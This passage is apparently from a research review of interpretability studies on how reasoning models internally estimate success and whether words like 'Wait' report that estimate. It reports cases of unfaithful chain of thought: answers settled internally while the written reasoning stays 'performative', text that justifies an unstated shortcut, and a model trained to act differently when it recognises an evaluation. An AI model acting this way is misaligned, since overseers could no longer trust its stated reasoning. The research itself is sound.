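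If training adjusts both estimates at once, minimizing the loss can make them less accurate. Suppose a problem leads half the time to certain success and half the time to certain failure. The true values are 0.5 at the start and then 1 or 0, which gives a loss of 0.25. Estimates of 0.5 and then 0.75 or 0.25 give a loss of only 0.125, so the probe would learn to understate the change in the chance of success. The standard remedy is to hold the later estimate fixed while adjusting the earlier one.

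Xu and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of the hidden state from which the probe could still predict success. They ranked the coordinates, which are the thousands of numbers that make up the hidden state, by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well with under 1% of the coordinates. Xu and colleagues call these *value neurons*. The removed coordinates might also contain the same information.

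The main test measured how well the probe could predict success from the question, before the model had written anything. Value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two sets of problems, compared with 0.62 for question length alone and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence before it tried the problem. At the end of a response, the value neurons' AUC was mostly above 0.8. Neither test measured how well value neurons predict success as a solution develops.

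The *dopamine neurons*, named after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards, track changes in value. To find them, Xu and colleagues ran continuations from the end of each paragraph and trained another probe to predict the change in sampled value, using only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. In the invented trace, this would keep only the mistaken sum and the "Wait".

In two worked examples, one coordinate in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made an error. But the average rank correlation between prediction and change across all layers was only 0.28. The task is also easier than the one at which the probes for fatal steps failed. The filter keeps only paragraphs that changed the value a lot, so the probe only has to classify each change as good or bad.

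The probe was still useful for choosing the next paragraph. When a model proposed four options at each step and the probe picked one, average accuracy on MATH-500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

### What happened when the value neurons were set to zero

Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The model solves 75.2% of MATH-500. As controls, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen either at random or with Wanda, a method for finding important parts of a network.

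| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random coordinates zeroed | Wanda's choice zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Removing these coordinates cuts accuracy from 75.2% to 1.2%, a fall so large that it looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of an estimate of success. A model without such an estimate might check the wrong steps or stop too early, but it should still be able to do algebra. In the models that Kang and colleagues studied, everything after the first proposed answer added only a few points of accuracy.

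Xu and colleagues argue that the damage is specific to reasoning. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 40.2 points on GSM8K and 16.0 on school science questions, but changed it by only +3.6 and −3.0 on two sets of factual questions. However, reasoning needs longer answers, which give the damage more chances to cause an error. If the damaged model made a serious error once in every 200 tokens on average, a 10-token answer would contain no serious errors 95% of the time, and a 300-token solution only 22%.

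They acknowledge two possible confounds. A probe trained on different samples might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Language models often have a few coordinates with far larger activations than the rest, and the network can depend on them for reasons unrelated to reward. In layer 2, zeroing coordinates chosen by four methods related to such outliers reduced performance by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This offers some reassurance about layer 2 but does not explain the much larger drop in layer 5.

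The same confound affects another of their findings. A base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning share about 44% of their top 1% of value neurons, far more than expected by chance. This suggests that the estimate exists before the model is rewarded for its answers, but unusually large coordinates would probably also stay in place during that training. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and credit an independent replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

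### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a general sense of whether things are going well, using data from a guessing game unrelated to mathematics. A player receives a paragraph and must rewrite it to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash. The only feedback is +1 or −1. After up to five attempts, the game moves to a new paragraph with the same criterion.

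Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 such games, using 50 criteria and playing the part of the smaller model Qwen3-8B. This let the researchers decide when the player would discover the criterion. They then ran the text through Qwen3-8B and recorded its hidden states in the first paragraph after the discovery. In the sentence "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the words before the dash come before the criterion is met, and the words after it come once success is assured. The *value axis* is the difference between the two averages,

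v = mean over games of [mean(h, tokens after) − mean(h, tokens before)].

They scored any other text by averaging the cosine similarity between its hidden states and v, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

On 25 new criteria, the axis from layers 21 and 22 separated tokens before success from tokens after it with an AUC above 0.95. It therefore captured something more general than dashes or metaphors. But in both the new and old games, the tokens after success always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position would also beat chance. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may have picked up features specific to the game. The evidence from other tasks is more convincing.

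In a test on AIME, Qwen3-8B answered 455 problems, and the researchers appended the question "Do you think your answer is correct?" The axis score just before the reply distinguished answers the model would mostly call correct from those it would mostly call incorrect, with an AUC above 0.75. This test targets felt confidence, because it compares the score with the model's own yes or no.

They also sampled ten solutions per problem and searched them for phrases such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "I made a mistake". Solutions containing any of these phrases had lower scores on average, even when compared at the same distance from the start. The score also dropped sharply just before the phrase appeared, as one would expect if "wait" reflects a fall in an internal estimate. However, the search counts phrases, so it includes re-checks that changed nothing.

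A test on computer code is less favourable. The score was usually higher for correct programs than for versions with bugs, but replacing the variable names with single letters made a larger difference, even though that doesn't stop a program from working. The axis must therefore respond partly to how orderly or familiar the code looks.

### Steering along the value axis

Jiang and colleagues then added multiples of v to the hidden states while the model worked. As they expected, the effects went in opposite directions.

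| | Steering towards high value | Steering towards low value |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether an unfinished AIME solution will succeed | more "yes" | more "no" |
| Solutions with phrases such as "Wait" | fewer | more |
| Programs | shorter, with fewer comments | longer, with rambling comments |

When asked whether the solution was *incorrect*, the model answered "yes" less often if it was steered towards high value, so the axis does more than favour the word "yes". Axes from several nearby layers had similar effects. These results are the best evidence so far that an internal sense of progress affects how much a model questions itself, but they don't show that it does so at the right moments.

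In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. Training raised the rate at which the copies picked their word from 27% to 88%. That word had the highest axis score in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, which is about chance. Training ten copies to avoid a word had a smaller opposite effect, with the avoided word scoring lowest in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

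The effect spread to unrelated work. When the researchers asked the trained models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as if someone had steered them towards high value. Putting a preferred word such as "keyboard" in a function's name doesn't make the function more likely to work, so training can raise the internal score without raising the real chance of success, and the model then explains less.

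Jiang and colleagues take two results to mean that the axis follows the model's confidence in its own course of action. Scores for the preferred word rose when it was part of the model's own response, but hardly at all when it was in the user's list. Steering the word in the list along the axis also didn't make the model choose it more often. Both results suggest that the axis doesn't measure how desirable the word is.

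### From Qwen3-8B to larger models

The method for finding a direction in Qwen3-8B can be reused in a larger model, but the direction itself can't simply be copied, because its numbers are tied to Qwen3-8B's coordinates. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the direction from the same kind of game in a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters, and it again generalised to new criteria.

They used the larger model for a different study, of a version trained to behave differently when it recognises a test. Its axis score was about 0.7 standard deviations higher for prompts it recognised as evaluations than for ordinary ones. The original model showed almost no difference. This makes it more likely that larger models have a similar direction, but it doesn't show that the score falls before "wait" or that steering changes self-checking at that size.

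It is also unclear how much Qwen3-8B was reasoning. About 65% of its AIME solutions contained none of the listed phrases, and more than half ended before 2,500 tokens. The distilled Llama model that Zhang and colleagues studied wrote nearly eight chunks per AIME problem, at about 1,650 tokens each. A model that writes "wait" dozens of times per problem may do so for reasons that have little to do with its estimate of success. The Qwen3-8B results show that such a direction can exist and can affect self-correction, but not how much of a larger reasoning model's self-checking depends on one.

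### How one small model checks its answers

The studies so far find quantities in hidden states but don't explain how the network computes them. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose a task simple enough to investigate that computation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's recipe. The model tries one combination after another and labels each. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it writes "(not 28)" after each failed attempt and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20.

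This regular format let them examine the hidden state just before the verdict. Their probe predicted whether the model had found a solution, which in this model is the same as predicting whether it would write "this" or "not". Accuracy usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers. Adding the probe's directions to the hidden states could make the model announce a solution it hadn't found or reject one it had.

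Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. In the later layers, they found vectors that promote words such as "success" or the Chinese for "failed". Removing the success-related vectors lowered the probability of "this", but it remained the most likely next word.

The model's ability to recognise a correct solution depended on *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers found that when the model reached the target number, 33 of the 576 heads attended to that number in the prompt. With these heads turned off, the model almost always failed to recognise a correct solution and kept searching. Turning off just three of them, all in the same layer, had nearly the same effect, while turning off random heads did not.

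The model therefore seems to check an answer by comparing it with the target number, and the words "this works" depend on that internal check. The comparison only tests whether two numbers match, so it requires no estimate of future success. The 83-to-67 trace has no target number to compare with, so the model would have to notice the double counting in some other way.

When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger model, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, they found it harder to disable and had to turn off hundreds of heads. Even then, the model often rejected a correct answer and recovered a moment later, writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Here "wait" marked the correction of a false alarm, so it followed an improvement in the model's assessment. Lee and colleagues conclude that they had found necessary parts of a larger mechanism.

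### Why a readable quantity may go unused

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b. The next word depends only on a, while b is 1 when the current answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. A probe could read correctness perfectly from b, but changing b would not change what the model writes. The success-related vectors in the Countdown model are a milder case, since removing them did not change the verdict.

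A probe can also produce an estimate of success that the model never forms. The hidden states might separately contain the length of the solution, the type of problem and whether two attempts agreed. A probe trained with the answer key can learn how to weight these, though the model may have no component that combines them. The eleven text features that nearly matched the probe of Subhnil and colleagues show how well ordinary clues like these can predict success.

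Subhnil and colleagues describe work by Yuan and colleagues in which steering along a correctness probe's direction did not consistently raise accuracy. We should expect this if the direction holds an estimate of success rather than the ability to solve problems, just as moving the needle on a fuel gauge doesn't add fuel. A better test of whether the model uses the estimate is whether steering affects when it checks, revises or stops. The value axis passes this test in Qwen3-8B, and steering along elicited confidence is another way to apply it.

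Steering can create unusual hidden states, so even a successful intervention may exaggerate how much an estimate affects the model's behavior. A stricter test would change the hidden state only as much as it naturally varies, for example between its values after the model writes an incorrect result of 83 and a correct result of 67, and count how often the model then writes "Wait".

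## Whether the words report the internal estimate

A model's hidden states can contain an estimate of success that never reaches the page. If its written judgments report that estimate, they should change when it changes. They can fail to do so in three ways:

- *Silence*: the model is internally sure but writes as if it were undecided.
- *False alarm*: the model writes doubt without any internal doubt.
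- *Delay*: the words and the internal change both occur, but well apart.

In the 83-to-67 trace, the model would be silent if it was still discussing 83 without expressing doubt when its hidden states already indicated 67. If it reached 67 and wrote "Wait, let me check that" while its hidden states indicated no uncertainty, that would be a false alarm. The word "Wait" would be late if the hidden states already indicated that 83 was wrong a paragraph before the first "Wait". The earlier table of re-checks used "false alarm" for the rejection of a right answer. Here the written doubt is compared with the hidden states, so doubting a right answer is an accurate report if the model really was unsure.

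### Predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for these failures in DeepSeek-R1 and in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Some came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and some from GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers cut each chain of thought at many points and used three methods to predict which option the model would finally choose:

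- An *attention probe* reads the hidden states of all the tokens so far, learns how much weight to give each one, and outputs a probability for each option.
- A *forced answer* comes from the model itself. The researchers end its reasoning early, prompt it for a letter, and compare the probabilities it gives to the four letters.
- A *text monitor*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the words and names the option the model seems to have settled on, or none.

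The probe has to combine many tokens to predict R1's final answer well. Its accuracy on MMLU, averaged over all cutting points, was 88.0%, compared with 31.9% for a probe that read one token at a time, which is close to chance. R1's current answer therefore doesn't seem to be readable at every token.

A large probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Boppana and colleagues checked this by training a probe on random labels, and it scored at chance. This is a weak control, because no probe could predict random labels for new questions. The forced answers are better evidence because the model itself produces them.

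### Silence on easy questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the chain, long before the monitor could. On R1's GPQA-Diamond chains, however, all three methods improved gradually and at about the same speed. Boppana and colleagues measure this contrast with a *performativity rate*, the average difference between the slopes of two accuracy curves over the chain.

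| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For example, if the probe's accuracy stays at 0.9 while the monitor's climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate is 0.6. A rate near zero means only that the two curves rise at about the same speed. The rate can therefore miss a gap that lasts for the whole chain, because it would be zero even if the monitor stayed 40 percentage points behind the probe throughout.

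In one MMLU example about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gives more than 90% to option B as soon as R1 has read the question. R1 still writes that it needs to "recall" the term, then goes through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence never changes.

Other cases of measured silence are more excusable, since they may come from the habit of putting the conclusion last. Someone who already favours B might go through the other options before saying so, and the researchers told the monitor to treat discussion of an option as neutral and to give no answer rather than guess too early.

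The later text was mostly unnecessary for getting the answer, though. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of its MMLU accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. They point out that training rewards correct answers and does little to encourage stating a conclusion early.

Smaller models seem to have less internal information that their written reasoning leaves out. The probe's average accuracy on MMLU fell from 88.0% for the full R1 to 73.4% for the distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 55.4% for the one with 1.5 billion. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the chain. If a model doesn't already have the answer internally, it has to work it out during the chain, which leaves less for the text to omit. Some of the difference could also come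 from badly trained probes, since those for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models varied erratically between layers.

*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) describes a similar pattern when the prompt gives away the answer. If the model is made to answer before finishing its chain of thought, its answer often matches the final one from near the beginning, and it can use the rest of the chain to justify that answer. This text can be fluent and plausible without mentioning the shortcut.

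In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues measured how much of a model's uncertainty a reader can recover from the text. They forced Qwen3-32B to answer at the end of each sentence and calculated the entropy of its answer,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. H is zero when the model is sure. On questions like those used for training, an attention probe explained 42% of the variation in H, and GPT-5.2 explained about 25% from the text alone. The text therefore contains a good part of the information, and the gap may exaggerate what is missing, since the probe had thousands of training examples and GPT-5.2 had at most a handful. On other sets of questions, every method did worse than always guessing the average.

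The researchers also tested whether a reader can tell when Qwen is about to stop thinking. Probes that predicted whether it would finish within 100 tokens had AUCs above 0.90, even when trained on other subjects. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on that test because it almost always predicted that Qwen was about to stop. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies also beat GPT-5.2, so the words contain clues that a capable reader can miss.

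The evidence that the model leaves its internal estimate unstated is strong on easy multiple-choice questions, where the probe and the forced answers agree. These experiments provide less evidence about long mathematical solutions, in which the model has to construct an answer such as 67 instead of choosing one of four letters.

### Being certain and being right

Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on the answer the model would *give*, whether or not it was correct. Let qₐ(s) be the probability that the model, continuing from the partial solution s, ends with answer a. Its certainty is the largest of these probabilities, and its value is the one for the correct answer a*:

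C(s) = maxₐ qₐ(s) and V(s) = q_{a*}(s).

Suppose a model almost never notices that it has counted the multiples of 6 twice. The table gives invented results for 100 continuations from three points.

| Text so far ends with | Continuations ending in 83 | Continuations ending in 67 | Certainty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so the answer is 83" | 97 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| "Wait, could some be counted twice?" | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
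| "83 − 16 = 67" | 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At the first point, the model is nearly certain of its answer, but its chance of success is only 0.03. When it writes "Wait", its certainty falls by almost half and its chance of success rises to 0.50. An accurate probe for the final answer would show a loss of confidence here, while an accurate critic would show a large increase in the chance of success.

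Value can never exceed certainty, so a model that splits its probability between several answers can't have a high chance of success. High certainty doesn't guarantee a high value, though. If certainty is 0.95, the value is 0.95 when the favoured answer is right and at most 0.05 when it is wrong. An accurate written report of certainty would therefore give no warning of the model's most confident mistakes. The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained to predict correctness similarly gave its highest scores to the failures with the least chance of recovery.

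Another of R1's answers in *Reasoning Theater* shows how this can happen. The question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 first favours option B, which would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in B rises to 90% as R1 works through the options. At step 38, R1 considers the difference between the two versions and changes its answer, and the probe's prediction changes with it. Just before that step, R1's chance of success depended on whether it would notice the version number, and the probe's 90% for option B doesn't measure that.

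A model can also be certain which answer it will give without believing that the answer is right. A student who always picks B when stuck isn't confident in B. In the same way, a model might choose B in 95% of continuations while estimating that B has only a 40% chance of being correct. If it then wrote "I'm not sure about this", it would be reporting its estimate accurately, even though a probe for the final answer would make it look confident.

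### False alarms

In an extreme example of repeated doubt from Ivanova and colleagues, Qwen3-32B solves a counting problem, gets 16, and then checks its work 13 times without changing its answer. The text alone can't show whether the model was still unsure at the thirteenth check.

Boppana and colleagues compared written doubt with internal certainty in R1's MMLU chains. They had the monitor mark *inflection points*, where the model backtracked, reconsidered earlier reasoning or expressed a sudden realisation. They called a chain highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout, and 215 of the 522 chains qualified.

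| Inflection points per step | Highly confident chains | Other chains |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Each step is a paragraph, so a 50-paragraph chain would contain about one inflection point if it were highly confident and about two otherwise. GPT-OSS had more in both groups, at 0.053 per step in highly confident chains and 0.096 in the others.

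*Reasoning Theater* makes a stronger claim in its abstract, that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. A twofold difference doesn't support that. The overall rate for R1 was 0.038 per step, which implies that about 28% of all steps were in highly confident chains. Those chains would then contain about 15% of the inflection points. The probability that a step is in a less confident chain therefore rises from about 72% to about 85% if the step is an inflection point, so an inflection point is a fairly weak signal of lower confidence.

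The table also doesn't directly test large shifts in belief. A chain in which the probe stays at 85% throughout has no such shift, but it counts as one of the "other" chains.

The true rate of false alarms may be higher than the rate in the table. The monitor's instructions were to be conservative and mark only genuine changes of course. A monitor that followed them would tend to leave out a "wait" that leads nowhere, which is the most likely kind of false alarm.

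Some of the apparent false alarms may be accurate reports. Like the student who always picks B, a model can have high confidence about which answer it will give but low confidence that the answer is right. Question difficulty could also explain some of the difference, as it could for the "Wait" probabilities that Hwang and colleagues recorded.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, asked models to rate their own confidence instead of using a probe. They studied two 4-billion-parameter models that answer questions about images, one trained to give calibrated ratings. For each phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck", they cut the chain just before the phrase and again at the end of its sentence, asking for a rating each time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rating changed by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases for the ordinary model and 49.0% for the calibrated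 one. Neither model's ratings fell systematically. In one case, the ordinary model expressed hesitation six times, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

A flaw in the method weakens this apparent evidence of false alarms. At both points, the researchers asked about the answer the model eventually gave. In the 83-to-67 trace, they would have asked about 67 before and after the model wrote "Wait, multiples of 6 are counted twice". That sentence is a reason to doubt 83, so it should raise confidence in 67. Confidence should fall only when the model doubts the answer it ends up giving.

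In another of their results, which is harder to explain away, the models gave higher ratings when they could not attend to any of the reasoning than when three quarters of it was hidden. The models were evidently not basing their ratings mainly on how the reasoning had gone. If so, a rating that stays the same after "wait" may be better evidence that the rating is insensitive to the reasoning than that the model had no real doubt.

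In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured whether each step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and recorded how much this altered the probability of the model's original final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. On MATH, about 35% of steps from the very large model Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, including some self-checks.

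But a low score doesn't show that the model wrote a self-check without doubt, because a check that starts from real doubt can still leave the answer unchanged. Most of the low-scoring steps were ordinary calculations rather than self-checks. The experiment therefore shows that models write many steps they don't use, but it doesn't show how often they express doubt they don't have.

### Delay

A model computes each word from its hidden states, so something inside the network always changes before "Wait" appears. The open question is whether that change happens only as the model chooses the word or several sentences earlier. A model may also write "Wait, let me check" out of habit and lose confidence in 83 only after the check reveals the double counting.

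Boppana and colleagues looked for a typical order between probe shifts and inflection points. They defined a *probe shift* as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. They compared how often an inflection point followed within ten steps of a shift with how often one occurred in stretches without a shift.

For R1 on MMLU, written reconsiderations were about twice as common after an internal shift, which suggests that the words followed the change. The pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. Reconsiderations hardly affected the chance of a later shift on either set of questions.

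The results for GPT-OSS were different. On both sets of questions, inflection points tended to come before shifts. On MMLU they also often came after shifts, with reconsiderations in 59% of the windows that began with a shift and 35% of those without one. On GPQA-Diamond, inflection points were less common after a shift. The results also changed substantially with the size of the window and the threshold for a shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that no simple rule describes the timing.

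Ten steps is a wide window. If R1's inflection points were spread evenly at 0.038 per step, about a third of all ten-step windows would contain one by chance. Such a comparison could easily miss a real lead or lag of one or two paragraphs.

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, presented at ICLR in 2026, uses hidden states to predict when backtracking will start. An automated procedure labelled 3% to 10% of the chunks in reasoning models' chains as backtracking. These chunks tended to cluster, so a model that has just revised something is more likely to revise again. Surface features of the text distinguished backtracking from other chunks with an AUC of up to 0.80. Linear probes on the hidden states did better at recognising current backtracking and at predicting that it would begin in the next step.

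At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary chunks, the best probe caught 47% of the backtracking ones. If 5% of chunks backtrack, then among 1,000 chunks the probe would flag about 24 of the 50 that backtrack and about 48 that don't, so only a third of its flags would be correct. The result is still evidence that the hidden states often change before the text does.

The probe might be detecting a plan to backtrack rather than a low estimate of success. *Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) identifies the parts of the network that lead to the change of course, and reports that the decision to change course precedes the word "Wait". In the one model whose mechanism the researchers mapped in full, a component that evaluates whether the current work is correct contributes to that decision. This evaluator already exists in the base model, and reinforcement learning adds a gate that combines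 it with another signal.

The sign of the gate depends on the subject, so an unfavourable internal evaluation might make "Wait" more likely on one kind of problem and less likely on another. If so, a reader couldn't assume that "Wait" always indicates the same kind of estimate, even if the model's estimate always influences the word.

The clearest sign that an internal change comes shortly before written doubt is the drop in the value-axis score that Jiang and colleagues saw just before phrases such as "Wait". This doesn't contradict the mixed results from Boppana's probe, because an internal sense of progress could fall before the model favours any other answer. Together, the results suggest that the internal change often comes first, but how long before is still unknown, and in GPT-OSS the written doubt sometimes seems to precede it.

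### Where a requested rating comes from

Knowing how a model produces any verbal judgment would make "Wait" easier to interpret. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how models produce confidence ratings when asked for them, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain" without any reasoning.

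The model might work out a rating only when it reads the request, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might form an estimate as it processes the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation at the line break immediately after the answer, which the model processes before it reads the request for a rating.

Several interventions pointed to this token:

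- Steering its hidden state towards high or low confidence moved the later rating in the same direction. Steering the next token had no effect.
- When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, the rating dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.
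- Transplanting the hidden state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite transplant raised it.

They then blocked routes that carry information between tokens. Preventing the last token of the prompt from attending to the question and answer barely affected the rating. With a short prompt, preventing that token from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, roughly twice as many as in a control. With a longer prompt, this block had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

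Interventions like these could create hidden states the model would never reach by itself, as discussed in the last section. Most of these interventions kept the states within the range of natural variation, though the stronger version of steering went slightly outside it on one of two measures. The transplants also reduce this concern, because the inserted state comes from another real question.

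The estimate also contains information beyond the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities, such as their mean and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Intervening just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, separately from generating the answer.

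"Automatically" may be slightly too strong for what they found. The prompt begins by telling the model that it will see a question and its earlier answer, which could signal that an assessment will follow. Yang and colleagues also cite work on text-only models in which swapping the answer left the distribution of ratings unchanged. That result is hard to explain if the ratings come from an estimate based on the answer, so the mechanism may differ between models.

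### From ratings to unprompted doubt

Kumaran and colleagues' result helps to explain how a model can have an internal estimate of its success without writing it down. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an internal assessment can't affect later text until the model puts it into words, because the model generates each token from the tokens before it. On this view, writing "Wait, is that correct?" lets the model act on an assessment that would otherwise have no effect.

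But later tokens can also attend to the hidden states of earlier ones. In Gemma, the estimate forms at the line break around layers 21 to 26, and a later token retrieves it around layers 30 to 36, with no words about confidence in between. An unwritten assessment can therefore affect what the model writes later.

Attention passes information only to higher layers of later tokens, so when a conclusion forms in the last few layers, later tokens have few or no layers left in which to use it. If the model writes the conclusion down, the next token can use it from the first layer onwards. Writing "Wait" could make a late-forming doubt usable in this way, though doubt could also have an effect without being written down.

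It is less clear whether a spontaneous "Wait" draws on the same estimate as a rating. Kumaran and colleagues ran some of their tests on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model that wrote a chain of thought before each trivia answer. Information about the eventual rating built up along the chain and peaked at its last token. The transplants and restorations at the line break worked again, but erasing the hidden state there had no effect, probably because the same information was available elsewhere in the chain. The model therefore seems to have something like a running estimate that it could consult while still working.

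Magistral nevertheless rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". A rating that rarely varies can't explain much variation in how often a model checks its work. The rating also concerns a finished answer, while "Wait" often refers to a single step or to an approach that has produced no answer yet. Cheng and colleagues did find some evidence of a link. Steering along their direction for elicited confidence changed the probability that the next token would begin backtracking, about as effectively as steering along a direction taken from examples of backtracking.

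## Whether words or hidden states decide the next step

Three explanations are possible when a model writes "Wait" after 83 and then finds the double counting. A drop in the model's internal estimate of success could produce the word, and the word could then lead to the re-check. The estimate could instead produce both, making the word a by-product. Or the model could write "Wait" out of habit, then re-check because text that begins this way usually continues with a check. Two experiments would distinguish these explanations.

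| Route | Does lowering the estimate make "Wait" likelier? | Does blocking the words prevent the re-check? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate to words to re-check | yes | yes |
| Estimate to words and to re-check | yes | no |
| Words to re-check, whatever the estimate | no | yes |

The routes can operate together, and experiments separate them less clearly than the table does. "Wait" is both a comment on the work and the first word of the re-check. An experimenter can change a hidden state without changing the existing text, but changing the text also changes every hidden state the model later computes from it.

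### One direction for confidence and for backtracking

Cheng and colleagues ran the first experiment in their three 32-billion-parameter models. Most of the chains contain only one distinct answer, so answer proposals differ mainly in whether the model stops there. They therefore measured the probability that the next token was a backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" while steering the last token of the proposal along the direction they had built from elicited confidence.

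For comparison, they built a *commitment direction* from the model's behaviour: the average hidden state at proposals where the model stopped, minus the average at proposals where it carried on. The table gives the difference in backtracking and in ratings between steering one way and steering the other. Backtracking was measured on 500 proposals, and ratings are on the 0-to-9 scale.

| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Rating, confidence direction | Rating, commitment direction |
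|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Cheng and colleagues built the confidence direction without using stopping decisions, but it changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did. The commitment direction, however, barely changed the ratings.

We would expect this if confidence is an input to the decision to stop, because changing an input changes the decision but not the other way round. The pattern across layers also fits this, since the confidence direction affects backtracking most in the middle layers, while the commitment direction keeps its effect through the last layers.

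But the transfer may have failed simply because the two directions promote different words. Cheng and colleagues found that the confidence direction promotes words like "questionable" at one end and "flawless" at the other. The commitment direction mainly promotes "But" and "However", so it would probably have little effect on which digit the model picks on a rating scale.

They also checked whether the confidence direction merely encodes how far the model has got, since later proposals tend to get higher ratings. They matched the high- and low-confidence proposals by position, which removed 83% of the difference in position, and rebuilt the direction from the matched proposals. The rebuilt direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

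### The same direction without steering

If models normally use this direction, its level should be higher at the proposals where they stop. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. Because a model either stops or doesn't, the highest possible correlation here was about 0.87.

| Correlation with stopping | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 |
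|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited rating, all attempts | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Elicited rating, incorrect attempts | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Confidence direction, all attempts | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Confidence direction, incorrect attempts | 0.36 | 0.58 | −0.03 |

In incorrect attempts, which a reader would most want to catch, the model's stated confidence rating barely predicts whether the model is about to stop. The hidden-state direction still predicts this in Olmo and Qwen, even though Cheng and colleagues derived it from those same ratings.

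The distilled model is the exception. Steering changes its backtracking more than it does in the other two models, but the direction's level without steering is unrelated to where the model stops. Cheng and colleagues point out that Olmo and Qwen were trained by reinforcement learning with checked answers, while this model was not. Like the distilled model discussed earlier, it may have copied when to stop from DeepSeek-R1 instead of relying on its own confidence.

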